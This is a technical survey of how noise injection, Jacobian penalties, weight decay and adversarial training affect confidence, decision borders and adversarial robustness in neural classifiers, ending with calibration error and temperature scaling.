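Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a small amount of noise amounts to penalising squared gradients. For one feature x, one output y, a target t and noise ξ with mean 0 and variance r², the steps are:

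1. Approximate the output at the noisy input: y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″.
2. Put this into the squared error ½(y(x + ξ) − t)² and keep terms up to ξ²: ½(y − t)² + ξ(y − t)y′ + ½ξ²[(y′)² + (y − t)y″].
3. Average over the noise. The term with ξ vanishes and ξ² becomes r²: ½(y − t)² + ½r²[(y′)² + (y − t)y″].

(Bishop's paper prints the last term with a further factor of ½, which makes no difference to the result.)

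The term with y″ is inconvenient because it has no lower bound and takes a lot of computation. Bishop's main result is that one can drop it when the noise is small. The function that minimises the total error gives the average target at each input, up to a correction of order r². The average of y − t at each input is therefore of order r², and multiplying it by r² gives a negligible term of order r⁴. Individual errors may be large, as long as they average out. The argument assumes a flexible network and plenty of data.

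For several features and outputs, the remaining penalty is

½r² Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²

This penalty is half the noise variance times the squared norm of the Jacobian, averaged over the data. A developer can minimise it directly instead of adding noise. In a later comparison of ways to control a network's complexity, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop recommended explicit penalties for most practical applications.

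With cross-entropy and separate sigmoid outputs, each term is divided by yₖ(1 − yₖ). The slope of a sigmoid output already contains this factor, and squaring the slope squares the factor, so one copy remains. For a single logistic unit the penalty is

½r² s(1 − s)‖w‖²

where s is the unit's output at the training input.

### Why the penalty can miss a steep border

The factor s(1 − s) is almost zero when the unit is saturated. Consider a logistic unit with one feature and a gain of 1000. Its slope is 250 at the border, but only 0.045 at a distance of 0.01. A penalty computed at a training input there hardly registers the border, even though it is so close. Wider noise does register it, because some noisy copies of the input land on the wrong side. The following table compares the average cross-entropy according to the small-noise formula with the actual average, for a correctly classified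 input at a distance of 0.01:

| Noise r | Small-noise formula | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 0.005 | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.009 | 4.0 |

The formula is accurate only while the noise is much narrower than the transition band, which is 0.009 wide here. Such noise almost never reaches the border. At r = 0.01, about 16% of the noisy copies cross it, and the formula's result is too low by a factor of almost 400. Bishop's theorem is still correct, but for this unit it applies only to noise too small to help.

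The penalty can even raise the gain instead of lowering it. At a distance of 0.01, s(1 − s)‖w‖² is 1,966 for a gain of 100, 4,392 for a gain of 240, 45 for a gain of 1000 and 0.008 for a gain of 2000. Once the confidence at the training input exceeds about 92% (about 82% for squared error), a higher gain lowers the penalty. Nayebi and Ganguli penalised the same factor, s(1 − s), to saturate their networks. A gradient penalty is therefore more likely to work if it acts from the start of training, while the weights are still small, than if a developer adds it to an already saturated network.

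Penalising the gradients of the logits instead of the probabilities prevents the output layer from hiding the slope, but saturated hidden units can still hide it. Here are the two three-class networks at the input 0.49, with true class A and a border 0.01 away:

| | Gentle, g = 20 | Steep, g = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without noise | 0.56 | 0.007 |
| Norm of the Jacobian of the logits | 107 | 0.64 |
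| Average loss with noise of 0.02 | 0.75 | 1.9 |

Without noise, both the loss and a Jacobian penalty favour the steep network. Noise that reaches the border reverses the order.

But on large inputs, noise that wide may destroy the image. Szegedy and colleagues found that a small sigmoid network made errors at an average distance of 1.62 from MNIST digits. The noise on each pixel would need a standard deviation of about 0.8 to push even 2.5% of the noisy copies across a flat border at that distance, and people can hardly read the digits when the standard deviation is 1.

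### Evidence from trained networks

Ma and colleagues derived the same weakness for a logistic classifier and then encountered it in practice. Their penalty, SOAR, uses the gradient and curvature of the loss to estimate how much an attack could raise the loss. For a logistic unit, the gradient term contains the difference between prediction and label, and the curvature term contains s(1 − s), so both approach zero when the unit is confident and correct. When Ma and colleagues computed the penalty at the training images, the networks became nearly 100% confident and masked their gradients. They therefore first moved each image by a random amount and one PGD step, and computed the penalty at the new point, where the network was less confident.

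They compared the result with ordinary adversarial training, using a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel:

| Test | Adversarial training | SOAR |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 42.9% | 56.1% |
| SimBA, which uses only confidence scores | 47.3% | 68.6% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Targeted attack with the DLR loss | 39.0% | 18.3% |

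SOAR looks better in the first three tests and clearly worse in the last two. Ma and colleagues suggest that their networks may have adapted to attacks based on cross-entropy, that they may still partly mask gradients, or that the approximation may be poor for larger changes. They add that masking cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks kept much of their accuracy under attacks that do not use gradients. Moving the point of evaluation therefore reduced the blind spot but did not remove it.

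Gradients also fade, though less severely, in networks trained in the usual way. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) traces this to training losses near zero. When the attack compensated for the fading, a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under FGSM fell by 8.7 percentage points without regularisation and by 4.5 with weight decay. Under PGD it fell by only 0.9 and 0.2 points. A penalty on the loss gradient would also weaken on images where the loss is near zero.

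Other results support the small-noise formula. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) extended it to noise in every layer except the output. At the random starting weights and in the first 100 training steps, the gradient penalty exceeded all the remaining terms combined. Networks trained with the penalty alone also followed nearly the same course as networks trained with noise. That comparison used ELU units, which level off on only one side, and weights at the start of training are small, so the agreement doesn't conflict with the failure for a unit with a gain of 1000. Camuto and colleagues also found that noise improved calibration.

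### Penalising the Jacobian of the logits

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, added λ/2 times the squared norm of the logits' Jacobian to the loss. Computing this norm exactly takes one backward pass per class, so they estimated it from the gradient of the dot product between the logits and a random unit vector. The squared length of this gradient, times the number of classes, equals the squared norm on average. One random vector per image was enough, and training on MNIST took about 1.3 times as long as usual.

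Their MNIST network used tanh units, which saturate much like sigmoids. With λ = 0.01 and the full training set, the results on test images were:

| Training | Accuracy | Norm of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 |

The Jacobian penalty reduced the Jacobian's norm thirtyfold with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, it reduced the norm from 115 to 4.0, but accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%.

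Shrinking the output weights and biases together would reduce the norm without moving the borders, so a smaller norm doesn't prove that the borders moved. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also drew the decision cells, the regions that the network assigns to one class, on random planes through test images. Without regularisation the cells were ragged. Weight decay made them smoother but not reliably larger, while the Jacobian penalty made them larger.

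The searches are stronger evidence than the random planes, which rarely contain the nearest error. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, the networks trained with the penalty withstood larger changes. They also did better than networks with adversarial training, but this comparison was weak because the adversarial training used single FGSM steps of at most 0.01 per pixel, whereas the PGD attack allowed changes of 0.125.

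A penalty computed only at training images can move borders farther from those images, even in a network whose units can saturate. The penalty probably worked because it acted on the logits throughout training, which gave the units less chance to saturate. Hoffman and colleagues did not report how saturated the hidden units were, so their results don't test this explanation.

On ImageNet, training with the penalty made the network more resistant to attacks but did not visibly improve its performance under random noise, possibly because it already handled such noise well. These results come from a single training run for each penalty strength.

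### Recent penalties

*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) adds noise to those features inside a network that correlate with the label in the training data but mislead on new data. It separates the resulting Jacobian penalty into a part that depends on the curvature of the cross-entropy and a part that penalises changes in all outputs equally. Only the first part fades as softmax saturates. A further term depends on the second derivatives of the logits, which are zero almost everywhere in ReLU networks, so the method uses GELU instead. Even small amounts of this noise improved results on data unlike the training set.

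Averaging can also hide a gradient. *ROAD* (2026) trains an image generator using a critic, a network that outputs many logits for each image. If one logit rises at a rate of 5 and another falls at the same rate, their average has a gradient of zero, so penalising the average's gradient would miss both changes. *ROAD* instead penalises the whole Jacobian, which it again estimates with random vectors.

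*DREG* (2026) penalises each layer separately, multiplying the size of a unit's weights by the unit's slope at its current input. This concentrates the penalty on sensitive units. As before, however, the penalty is small for a saturated unit, even when the input is close to the border. With a gain of 1000 and a distance of 0.01 from the border, the product is 0.045, the same as the slope calculated above.

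The "Jacobian penalization" in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) concerns derivatives with respect to the weights, so its results have little bearing on distances in input space.

### Choosing the amount of noise or the size of the penalty

The example with two training inputs shows how the right amount of noise depends on the gap between the classes. The inputs are 2m apart, so each is m from the best border:

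| Noise r | Confidence of the best unit at the training inputs | Width of its transition band, relative to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1m | almost 100% | 2% |
| 0.5m | 99.97% | 57% |
| m | 88% | 230% |
| 2m | 62% | 920% |

If the input noise is only a tenth as large as the gap between classes, the trained sigmoid can still be almost a step function, while noise twice as large as the gap makes its outputs uncertain even on the training data. When the gap is wide in some places and narrow in others, no single noise level suits all inputs.

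The size of the sensor errors, if known, is a natural starting value for the noise level. Otherwise, Reed and Marks refer to cross-validation, in which several values are tried and compared on data held out of training. They also suggest using held-out data to adjust the gains after training, which is much faster than retraining but doesn't move the hidden units' hyperplanes.

In *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) give a procedure for choosing the weight λ of a penalty. They first measure the average penalty of an ordinary network on ten batches of data. They then set λ so that the weighted penalty equals the cross-entropy of random guessing, which is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for ten classes. From there they adjust λ, training for one pass through the data with each new value. They lower λ if the cross-entropy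 on the training data rises to the level of guessing and raise it otherwise, looking for the largest value that does not harm accuracy.

Fidel and colleagues combine a Jacobian penalty with a second penalty that compares each unit's output at a training input with its output at five random points a fixed distance away. Because these points can lie beyond a nearby border, the second penalty can detect a step in the output that doesn't show up in the gradient. It is also meant to bring the gradients of the loss near the training data close to zero, so they included an attack that follows the decision border without needing gradients.

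If the penalty is too strong, the network cannot distinguish the classes. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* explains that where the Jacobian is zero, only constant terms separate the logits, and weight decay limits their size. The first sign is usually a drop in accuracy on unchanged training inputs. Hoffman and colleagues found that a moderate penalty could typically double the size of the input change needed to cause a misclassification without much loss of accuracy.

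Too little noise is harder to notice than too much, because accuracy stays high. One sign is that the training loss is nearly the same with and without the noise, which means that few noisy copies reach a decision border. This is reassuring only if a search also finds no errors nearby. A small Jacobian norm can't replace that search, as the steep network's 0.64 shows.

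## What weight decay does to confidence and to the border

Weight decay lowers the sigmoid's gain, so confidence changes less abruptly at the border. It can also move the border. The two effects need separate evidence, because a classifier can become less confident without becoming more robust to adversarial inputs.

### Lower confidence with the border in place

Consider one feature and two equally common training inputs, −1 with label 0 and 1 with label 1. A logistic unit with weight w and its border at 0 has a mean cross-entropy of ln(1 + exp(−w)). Weight decay adds λw², which gives the total a minimum at a finite weight:

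| λ | Best weight | Confidence at the training inputs | Width of the transition band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.6 | 99.9% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 94% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 56% | 41 |

The border stays at 0 in all three cases, 1 away from each training input.

Weight decay also reverses the ranking of the three-class networks from the earlier sections. Here are their losses on the training inputs 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, with λ = 0.0001 and no penalty on the biases:

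| Network | Mean loss | Sum of squared weights | Loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, g = 20 | 0.64 | 1,100 | 0.75 |
| Gentle, output weights and biases ten times as large | 0.009 | 30,800 | 3.1 |
| Steep, g = 1000 | 0.009 | 2,000,300 | 200 |

The gentle network has the highest loss of the three before the weight decay penalty is added, and by far the lowest total loss after. But its borders are no farther from the data than those of the other two.

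Weight decay still shrinks the weights of a saturated unit, even if the gradient of the loss is zero. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step of gradient descent then shrinks a weight by 0.01%, so a weight of 1000 would take about 39,000 steps to fall to 20. This is a slow, automatic version of Duch's remedy of shrinking all the weights.

Weight decay leaves the unit's hyperplane in place if it shrinks the bias in proportion to the weights. The unit h₁ in the steep network has a weight of 1000 and a bias of −500, so it switches at x = 0.50. If both shrink by 10%, it still switches there. However, many developers exempt biases from weight decay. If only the weight shrinks by 10%, the switching point moves to 0.556, past the training inputs at 0.51 and 0.53. Training then has to move it back to reduce the loss on those inputs.

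### How the weights change which inputs count

With several features, weight decay can also rotate the border. Tanay and Griffin explain this by separating the length of the weight vector from its direction. Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let d be the signed distance from the border, so that yd is positive for a correctly classified input. The logit is ‖w‖d, and the loss on one input is

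ln(1 + exp(−‖w‖yd))

The length ‖w‖ therefore rescales the distances in the loss. Very large weights, as described earlier, leave only misclassified inputs with a noticeable loss. When ‖w‖ is small, the loss is approximately

ln 2 − ½‖w‖yd

When weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, every input influences the border about equally, however far away it is. Suppose two inputs are each 0.4 from the border, one on the correct side and one on the wrong side. With ‖w‖ = 0.1, moving the border away from the correctly classified input lowers its loss 96% as fast as moving the border toward the misclassified input lowers that input's loss. With ‖w‖ = 25, it lowers the loss only 0.005% as fast.

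For a given small ‖w‖, minimising the loss therefore amounts to maximising the mean of yd over the training data. If the classes are equally large and have the centres i and j, this mean is easy to compute:

1. Divide the weights and the bias by ‖w‖, which gives a vector ŵ of length 1 and a bias b′. The signed distance of an input x is then ŵ·x + b′.
2. The mean of yd is ŵ·j + b′ for the class with y = 1 and −(ŵ·i + b′) for the other class.
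3. The average of the two is ½ŵ·(j − i), because the biases cancel.
4. If θ is the angle between ŵ and the line that joins the centres, then

mean distance = ½‖j − i‖ cos θ

Tanay and Griffin call θ the tilting angle. If the centres are 10 apart, the mean distance is 5 at 0 degrees, 2.5 at 60 degrees and 0.87 at 80 degrees. The distance is largest for the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer centre.

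A border can tilt a long way with little effect on accuracy on test data from the same distribution. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, give the example of normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Turning the weight vector from 9 to 81 degrees toward the second direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the inputs. But typical distances to the border shrink to about a sixth, and a small change in the second direction, where the data hardly vary, can now cross it.

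### The widest margin

A classifier can have large weights and still have a border that isn't close to the data. Soudry and colleagues proved that as unregularised gradient descent enlarges the weights of a linear classifier on separable data, the direction of the weights approaches that of the widest-margin border, which is as far as possible from the nearest training input.

Through the loss, a correctly classified input's influence on the border falls roughly as exp(−‖w‖d), where d is its distance from the border. With ‖w‖ = 10, an input 0.4 from the border has about 55 times as much influence as one 0.8 away. With ‖w‖ = 50, it has about 485 million times as much. As ‖w‖ keeps growing, only the nearest inputs end up determining the border's direction.

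The theorem is compatible with Tanay and Griffin's argument because it concerns the smallest distance, not the mean. A few unusual inputs can make the two very different. Suppose 90% of the training inputs of class 1 are at (5, 0) and 10% at (−1, 0.5), and class 0 is the mirror image, with 90% at (−5, 0) and 10% at (1, −0.5). A straight border can separate the classes perfectly, but only by relying heavily on the second feature. These are the logistic classifiers with the lowest total of cross-entropy and weight decay:

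| λ | Length of the weight vector | Tilting angle | Distance of typical inputs | Distance of unusual inputs | Confidence on typical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2° | 5.0 | −0.98 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 58° | 2.6 | −0.10 | 98.4% |
| 0.0001 | 9.4 | 81° | 0.75 | 0.35 | 99.9% |
| Approaching 0 | Unlimited | 85° | 0.42 | 0.42 | Approaching 100% |

(A negative distance means that the input is on the wrong side.)

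The last row shows the border with the widest margin. It is the only straight border that keeps every training input at least 0.42 away, but it is one-twelfth as far from the typical inputs as the border for λ = 1. As weight decay gets weaker, confidence on the typical inputs rises and smaller changes push them across the border. Lowering the confidence afterwards would not move the border back. Dividing the weights for λ = 0.0001 by 4.2 would also give 84% confidence on the typical inputs, but they would still be 0.75 from the border.

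Which border is better depends on whether the unusual inputs are labeled correctly. If they are mislabeled, strong weight decay helps by keeping the model from fitting them. If they are labeled correctly, the model trained with strong weight decay misclassifies 10% of the data.

Tanay and Griffin produced the same effect with 100 × 100 pixel images. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new images. A linear support vector machine with regularisation had a tilting angle of about 3 degrees and a training error rate of 2.2%. Without regularisation it made no training errors, but the angle was 87 degrees and barely visible changes to an image could fool it.

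The margin approaches its widest value slowly during training. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves it. A classifier trained for a realistic time may therefore have neither a large mean distance nor the widest margin.

The theorem also applies more narrowly than its usual summary suggests. It covers plain gradient descent, and in an example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam settled on a different direction. Their classifier has no bias. If a bias is added as an extra weight, the limit keeps it small too and no longer has exactly the widest margin. Training with a fixed strength of weight decay generally doesn't give the widest margin either.

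### Evidence from linear classifiers

The clearest evidence that weight decay can move a border comes from handwritten 3s and 7s. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, repeated Goodfellow and colleagues' test of a logistic unit under FGSM with ε = 0.25, this time with weight decay. They also tried a version called L1 decay, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the squares. In some runs they used the average 3 minus the average 7 as the starting weights, which is the direction of the nearest-centroid classifier:

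| Classifier | Errors on unchanged digits | Errors under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7, no training | 5.2% | 60% |
| Same start, trained with L2 decay, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |

The gain of a single logistic unit has no effect on whether FGSM succeeds, so these improvements must come from different borders rather than lower gain. The second row also shows that the direction between the class averages accounts for most of the improvement. The improvement came with more than twice as many errors on unchanged digits, a milder version of the trade-off that Szegedy and colleagues found in their linear classifiers.

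With L1 decay of λ = 32, the error rate under FGSM fell to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues doubted that this classifier would withstand other kinds of change. They recommended plotting accuracy over the full range of perturbation sizes, and for several norms, instead of reporting a single accuracy value.

Tanay and Griffin measured the tilting angle directly, also on 3s and 7s. As they weakened the regularisation of a support vector machine, the angle rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. The test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. Weakening it further tilted the border more toward directions in which the images hardly vary, which reduced the training error but not the test error.

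They also used these digits to dispute the explanation that classifiers are fooled because small changes add up over many pixels. When they enlarged the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the change needed to get 99% of them misclassified grew from a Euclidean length of 4.6 to 31, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. More pixels give an attacker more places to make changes, but the original pixel values also contribute more to the total input. Small changes do add up, but a large number of features alone does not bring the border closer to the data.

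The benefit of weight decay depends on how a developer scales the features. If the developer multiplies a feature by 1,000, a weight of 1 on the new feature has the same effect as a weight of 1,000 on the old one, but the penalty falls from 1,000,000 to 1. Common preprocessing steps similarly stretch the features that vary least. After Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance, the best regularised classifier had a test error of only 1.2% but a tilting angle of about 86 degrees. After whitening, which rescales combinations of pixels to equal variance, the angle was 90 degrees to two decimal places in their units, and changes of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could alter the predicted class. Rounding had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them.

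### Evidence from networks with hidden layers

No single angle describes a network's border, and shrinking all the weights can leave the border unchanged. Galloway and colleagues note that in a ReLU network without biases or normalisation layers, multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies the logits by c^L, where L is the number of layers. With four layers, shrinking the weights by 10% shrinks the logits by 34% and leaves every predicted class the same. Any movement of the border must come from training while the weights are small.

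Tanay and Griffin tested for such movement by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with a weight decay of 0.0001 and again with 0.1, keeping the other settings the same. The network trained with 0.1 had a lower test error, 1.2% compared with 1.6%, and almost no gap between training and test errors.

A network with low gain needs a longer change to an image to reach a given confidence, even if its border is in the same place. To remove this effect, they divided each network's logits by a constant, its temperature, chosen so that the median confidence on the test images was 95%. They then changed one image of each digit step by step until the network assigned it to a chosen wrong class with the same 95% confidence. The network with strong weight decay still needed longer changes, and the changes looked more like parts of digits. This is evidence that the border really moved,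 although a comparison of ten images can't show how far it moved on average.

They also suggest that the argument extends to other activation functions if ‖w‖ is replaced by the length of the logit's gradient. Dividing the logit by this length gives an estimate of the distance to the border, but the estimate fails for saturated units. In the steep three-class network at x = 0.49, A's logit exceeds B's by 5 and the slope of this difference is 0.45, so the estimated distance is 11, while the true distance is 0.01.

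*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found that weight decay had a clear effect only on confidence. The paper trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, using several strengths of weight decay, and attacked them with FGSM. The average confidence curves for the different weight decay strengths were well separated. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger, so no weight decay strength was consistently more accurate. These results show that lower confidence is poor evidence of a more distant border. They do not prove that the borders were equally close to the data, because FGSM takes only one step and may miss nearby errors.

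Weight decay helped modestly in other experiments. Galloway and colleagues trained a network with four layers and about 185,000 weights on CIFAR-10. Against PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 16/255, weight decay usually raised its accuracy by three to six percentage points. The network without weight decay did better against larger changes, but accuracy there had fallen to around 15%.

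In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) compared two networks on photographs of house numbers, one with weight decay and one without. Weight decay lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 94% to 90%, but performance declined more gradually as an adversarial attack grew stronger. The gradients of the network without weight decay vanished before the attack reached full strength, so this network may have been easier to fool than the results indicate.

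Tanay and Griffin report that weight decay helped less as their networks became more non-linear. They could not tell whether the cause was superficial, such as poorly controlled logits, or a basic limit of the method. A saturated sigmoid network is about as non-linear as a network can be, and the networks in these experiments used ReLU units, at least where the papers specify the units. The results are therefore weak evidence that weight decay moves the borders of sigmoid networks away from the data.

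### Adversarial training as an alternative

Adversarial training acts on the distance directly. For a linear classifier, the worst change of length ε moves an input straight toward the border and replaces yd with yd − ε. The loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(−‖w‖(yd − ε)))

Galloway and colleagues describe adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss, whereas weight decay stretches or compresses the loss. For a correctly classified input 0.4 from the border, with ‖w‖ = 25, an attack with ε = 0.4 moves the input onto the border and raises the loss from 0.00005 to 0.69. Adversarial training can therefore push the border away from correctly classified inputs even if the gain is high.

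The shift becomes harmful when ε is too large. If two training inputs are 2m apart and ε exceeds m, at least one of the attacked inputs is on the wrong side of any border. A weight of zero then gives the lowest loss, with a probability of 50% for each class. When Galloway and colleagues trained a logistic unit on 3s and 7s with ε = 0.5, it failed to learn. With ε = 0.25, it reached about 96% accuracy on unchanged digits and 71% under FGSM, compared with 41% under FGSM for the classifier with weight decay. But an attacker could reduce its accuracy to chance by setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to white, while the classifier with weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks.

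On a maxout network with several layers, adversarial training did much better than weight decay. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks they trained with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from choosing the direction of the change. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident when it was wrong, with an average confidence of 81.4% on its errors, compared with 97.6% for the original network.

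In the same study, a network with L1 weight decay of 0.0025 on its first layer never got below 5% error on the training set, and smaller values brought no benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that L1 decay is too pessimistic for such networks because it keeps pushing the weights down after the network has achieved a good margin, and because it treats every output as if an attacker could disturb it separately. Galloway and colleagues object that the experiment was one brief trial, and that the paper doesn't report the network's depth or the length of training. The result shows that weight decay can't simply replace adversarial training in a network with hidden layers, but not that every form of weight decay must fail.

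Which network is more accurate also depends on how the images are changed. Galloway and colleagues compared their small CIFAR-10 network, trained with weight decay, with a much larger, adversarially trained one. The larger network was more accurate for small changes under the maximum norm, the kind it had trained on, and the small one was more accurate only above 40/255 per pixel. When they swapped 26% of the pixel values at random, the small network had 63% accuracy and the larger one 32%. An ordinarily trained network of the larger size had 15%. The small network and the adversarially trained one differed in size and depth as well as in training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

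Galloway and colleagues consider weight decay sounder than adversarial training, but their results support using both. They report that adversarial training was the only approach whose benefit had survived two critical re-evaluations of published defences, and that the two methods complement each other when ε is small. Adversarial training may add little to a classifier that already has a good border. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) found that it hardly improved a logistic classifier of 3s and 7s that already had suitable starting weights and weight decay. Of their versions with different numerical precision in the weights, the one most accurate on unchanged digits was also the easiest to fool, even though it had been trained on attacked images.

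### Choosing the strength

No value of λ suits every problem. The values above range from 0.0001 to 32, but they aren't directly comparable because some developers average the loss over the data and others sum it. Some also include a factor of ½ in the penalty. A practical method is to train networks with values that differ by a factor of ten, then try finer steps around the best one. For support vector machines on pairs of MNIST digits, Tanay and Griffin tried 81 values between 0.1 and 10,000,000.

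Soudry and colleagues recommend using the error rate on held-out data to decide when to stop training, because the loss can rise while the error rate falls. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) supports a similar rule for λ. Choosing the λ with the fewest held-out errors and then correcting the confidence with temperature scaling gave the lowest test error and good calibration.

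However, the error rate alone does not show whether the border is tilted. Among values of λ with similar error rates, a developer can choose the one for which a search finds the longest distances to an error. These distances should be measured to the border itself. If they are measured to a confident error instead, the networks' temperatures should be matched first, because weight decay lowers confidence and can lengthen that distance even when the border has not moved.

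If λ is too large, the classifier underfits. Its training and test errors are both high and nearly equal, and its confidence is low even on easy inputs. In the example with two training inputs, the classifier is only 56% confident at λ = 1, although the inputs are perfectly separable. The border may also be in the wrong place even if its direction is good, because the mean distance does not depend on the bias. Tanay and Griffin saw this with 1s and 8s, where the strongest regularisation led to very high errors. Some architectures tolerate less weight decay than others. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa describe the large image classifiers of the time as very fragile under strong weight decay, and suspect that this discouraged researchers from studying weight decay as a defence.

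### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of large models mostly examine weight decay for reasons other than its effect on confidence or the decision border. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), earlier work found that it improves generalisation and training stability in language models. Developers usually apply it through AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. Ordinary Adam divides the gradients of both the loss and the penalty by a running estimate of each weight's gradient size, which changes how strongly each weight shrinks.

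Whether weight decay helps a language model depends on how often the model trains on the same data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared models with a billion parameters. In a single pass through 96 billion tokens (words or parts of words), models without weight decay learned faster. In 96 passes through one billion tokens, removing weight decay badly hurt ordinary language models, which predict one token after another. This fits the example with unusual inputs, since a model that trains on each text only once has little chance to fit its peculiarities.

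In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger weight decay in the main phase of training made language models easier to adapt to new tasks later. Some models that performed worse than others after the first phase performed better after the second, so performance after the first phase is not always the right basis for choosing λ. The paper reports loss and accuracy on text, but no distances to a decision border.

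Some networks become harder to fool only long after they have fitted the training data, and there is evidence that weight decay can delay this change in image classifiers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Humayun and colleagues of such a delay, and therefore uses no weight decay in most of its experiments. It also finds delayed robustness in transformers. By contrast, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports that more passes through the data raise accuracy on unchanged inputs but lower it under attack, and that robustness also depends on the starting weights. The two findings may describe different stages of training. Either way, comparing weight decay settings at a single stopping time can be misleading.

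Model size may matter more than training method for some kinds of disturbance. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average rate at which disturbed images fooled vision models fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, largely regardless of how the models were trained. That average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, but not searches for the nearest error, so large models may still need adversarial training against deliberately chosen changes.

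## Correcting confidence, and what calibration cannot repair

A developer can also correct a trained network's confidence scores without changing the network. This takes little computation and need not reduce accuracy. But it doesn't move the decision border, and it can't recover differences between inputs that saturated hidden units have erased.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, computes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

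ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total number. For example, 1,000 predictions might fall into three bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

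The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 percentage points. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 10 points.

A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 70% of all inputs belong to class 1, a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts class 1 with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. Underconfidence and overconfidence within a bin can also cancel out. Suppose a network is 90% confident about 200 inputs, and gets all of the first 100 right but only 80 of the other 100. The bin's accuracy is 90%, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although the network is underconfident on the first half and overconfident on the second.

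### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made calibration a prominent concern for image classifiers. The paper compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet. The paper also cites a 2005 study that found neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Duch's plots from 2003 suggest that this did not hold for every network of the time.

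In Guo and colleagues' experiments, calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside a network during training) and less weight decay. As weight decay increased, the expected calibration error (ECE) kept falling well past the point of best accuracy, so calibration and accuracy were best at different settings. Late in training, the ResNet's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the same images rose. Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues don't claim to have established what causes the miscalibration.

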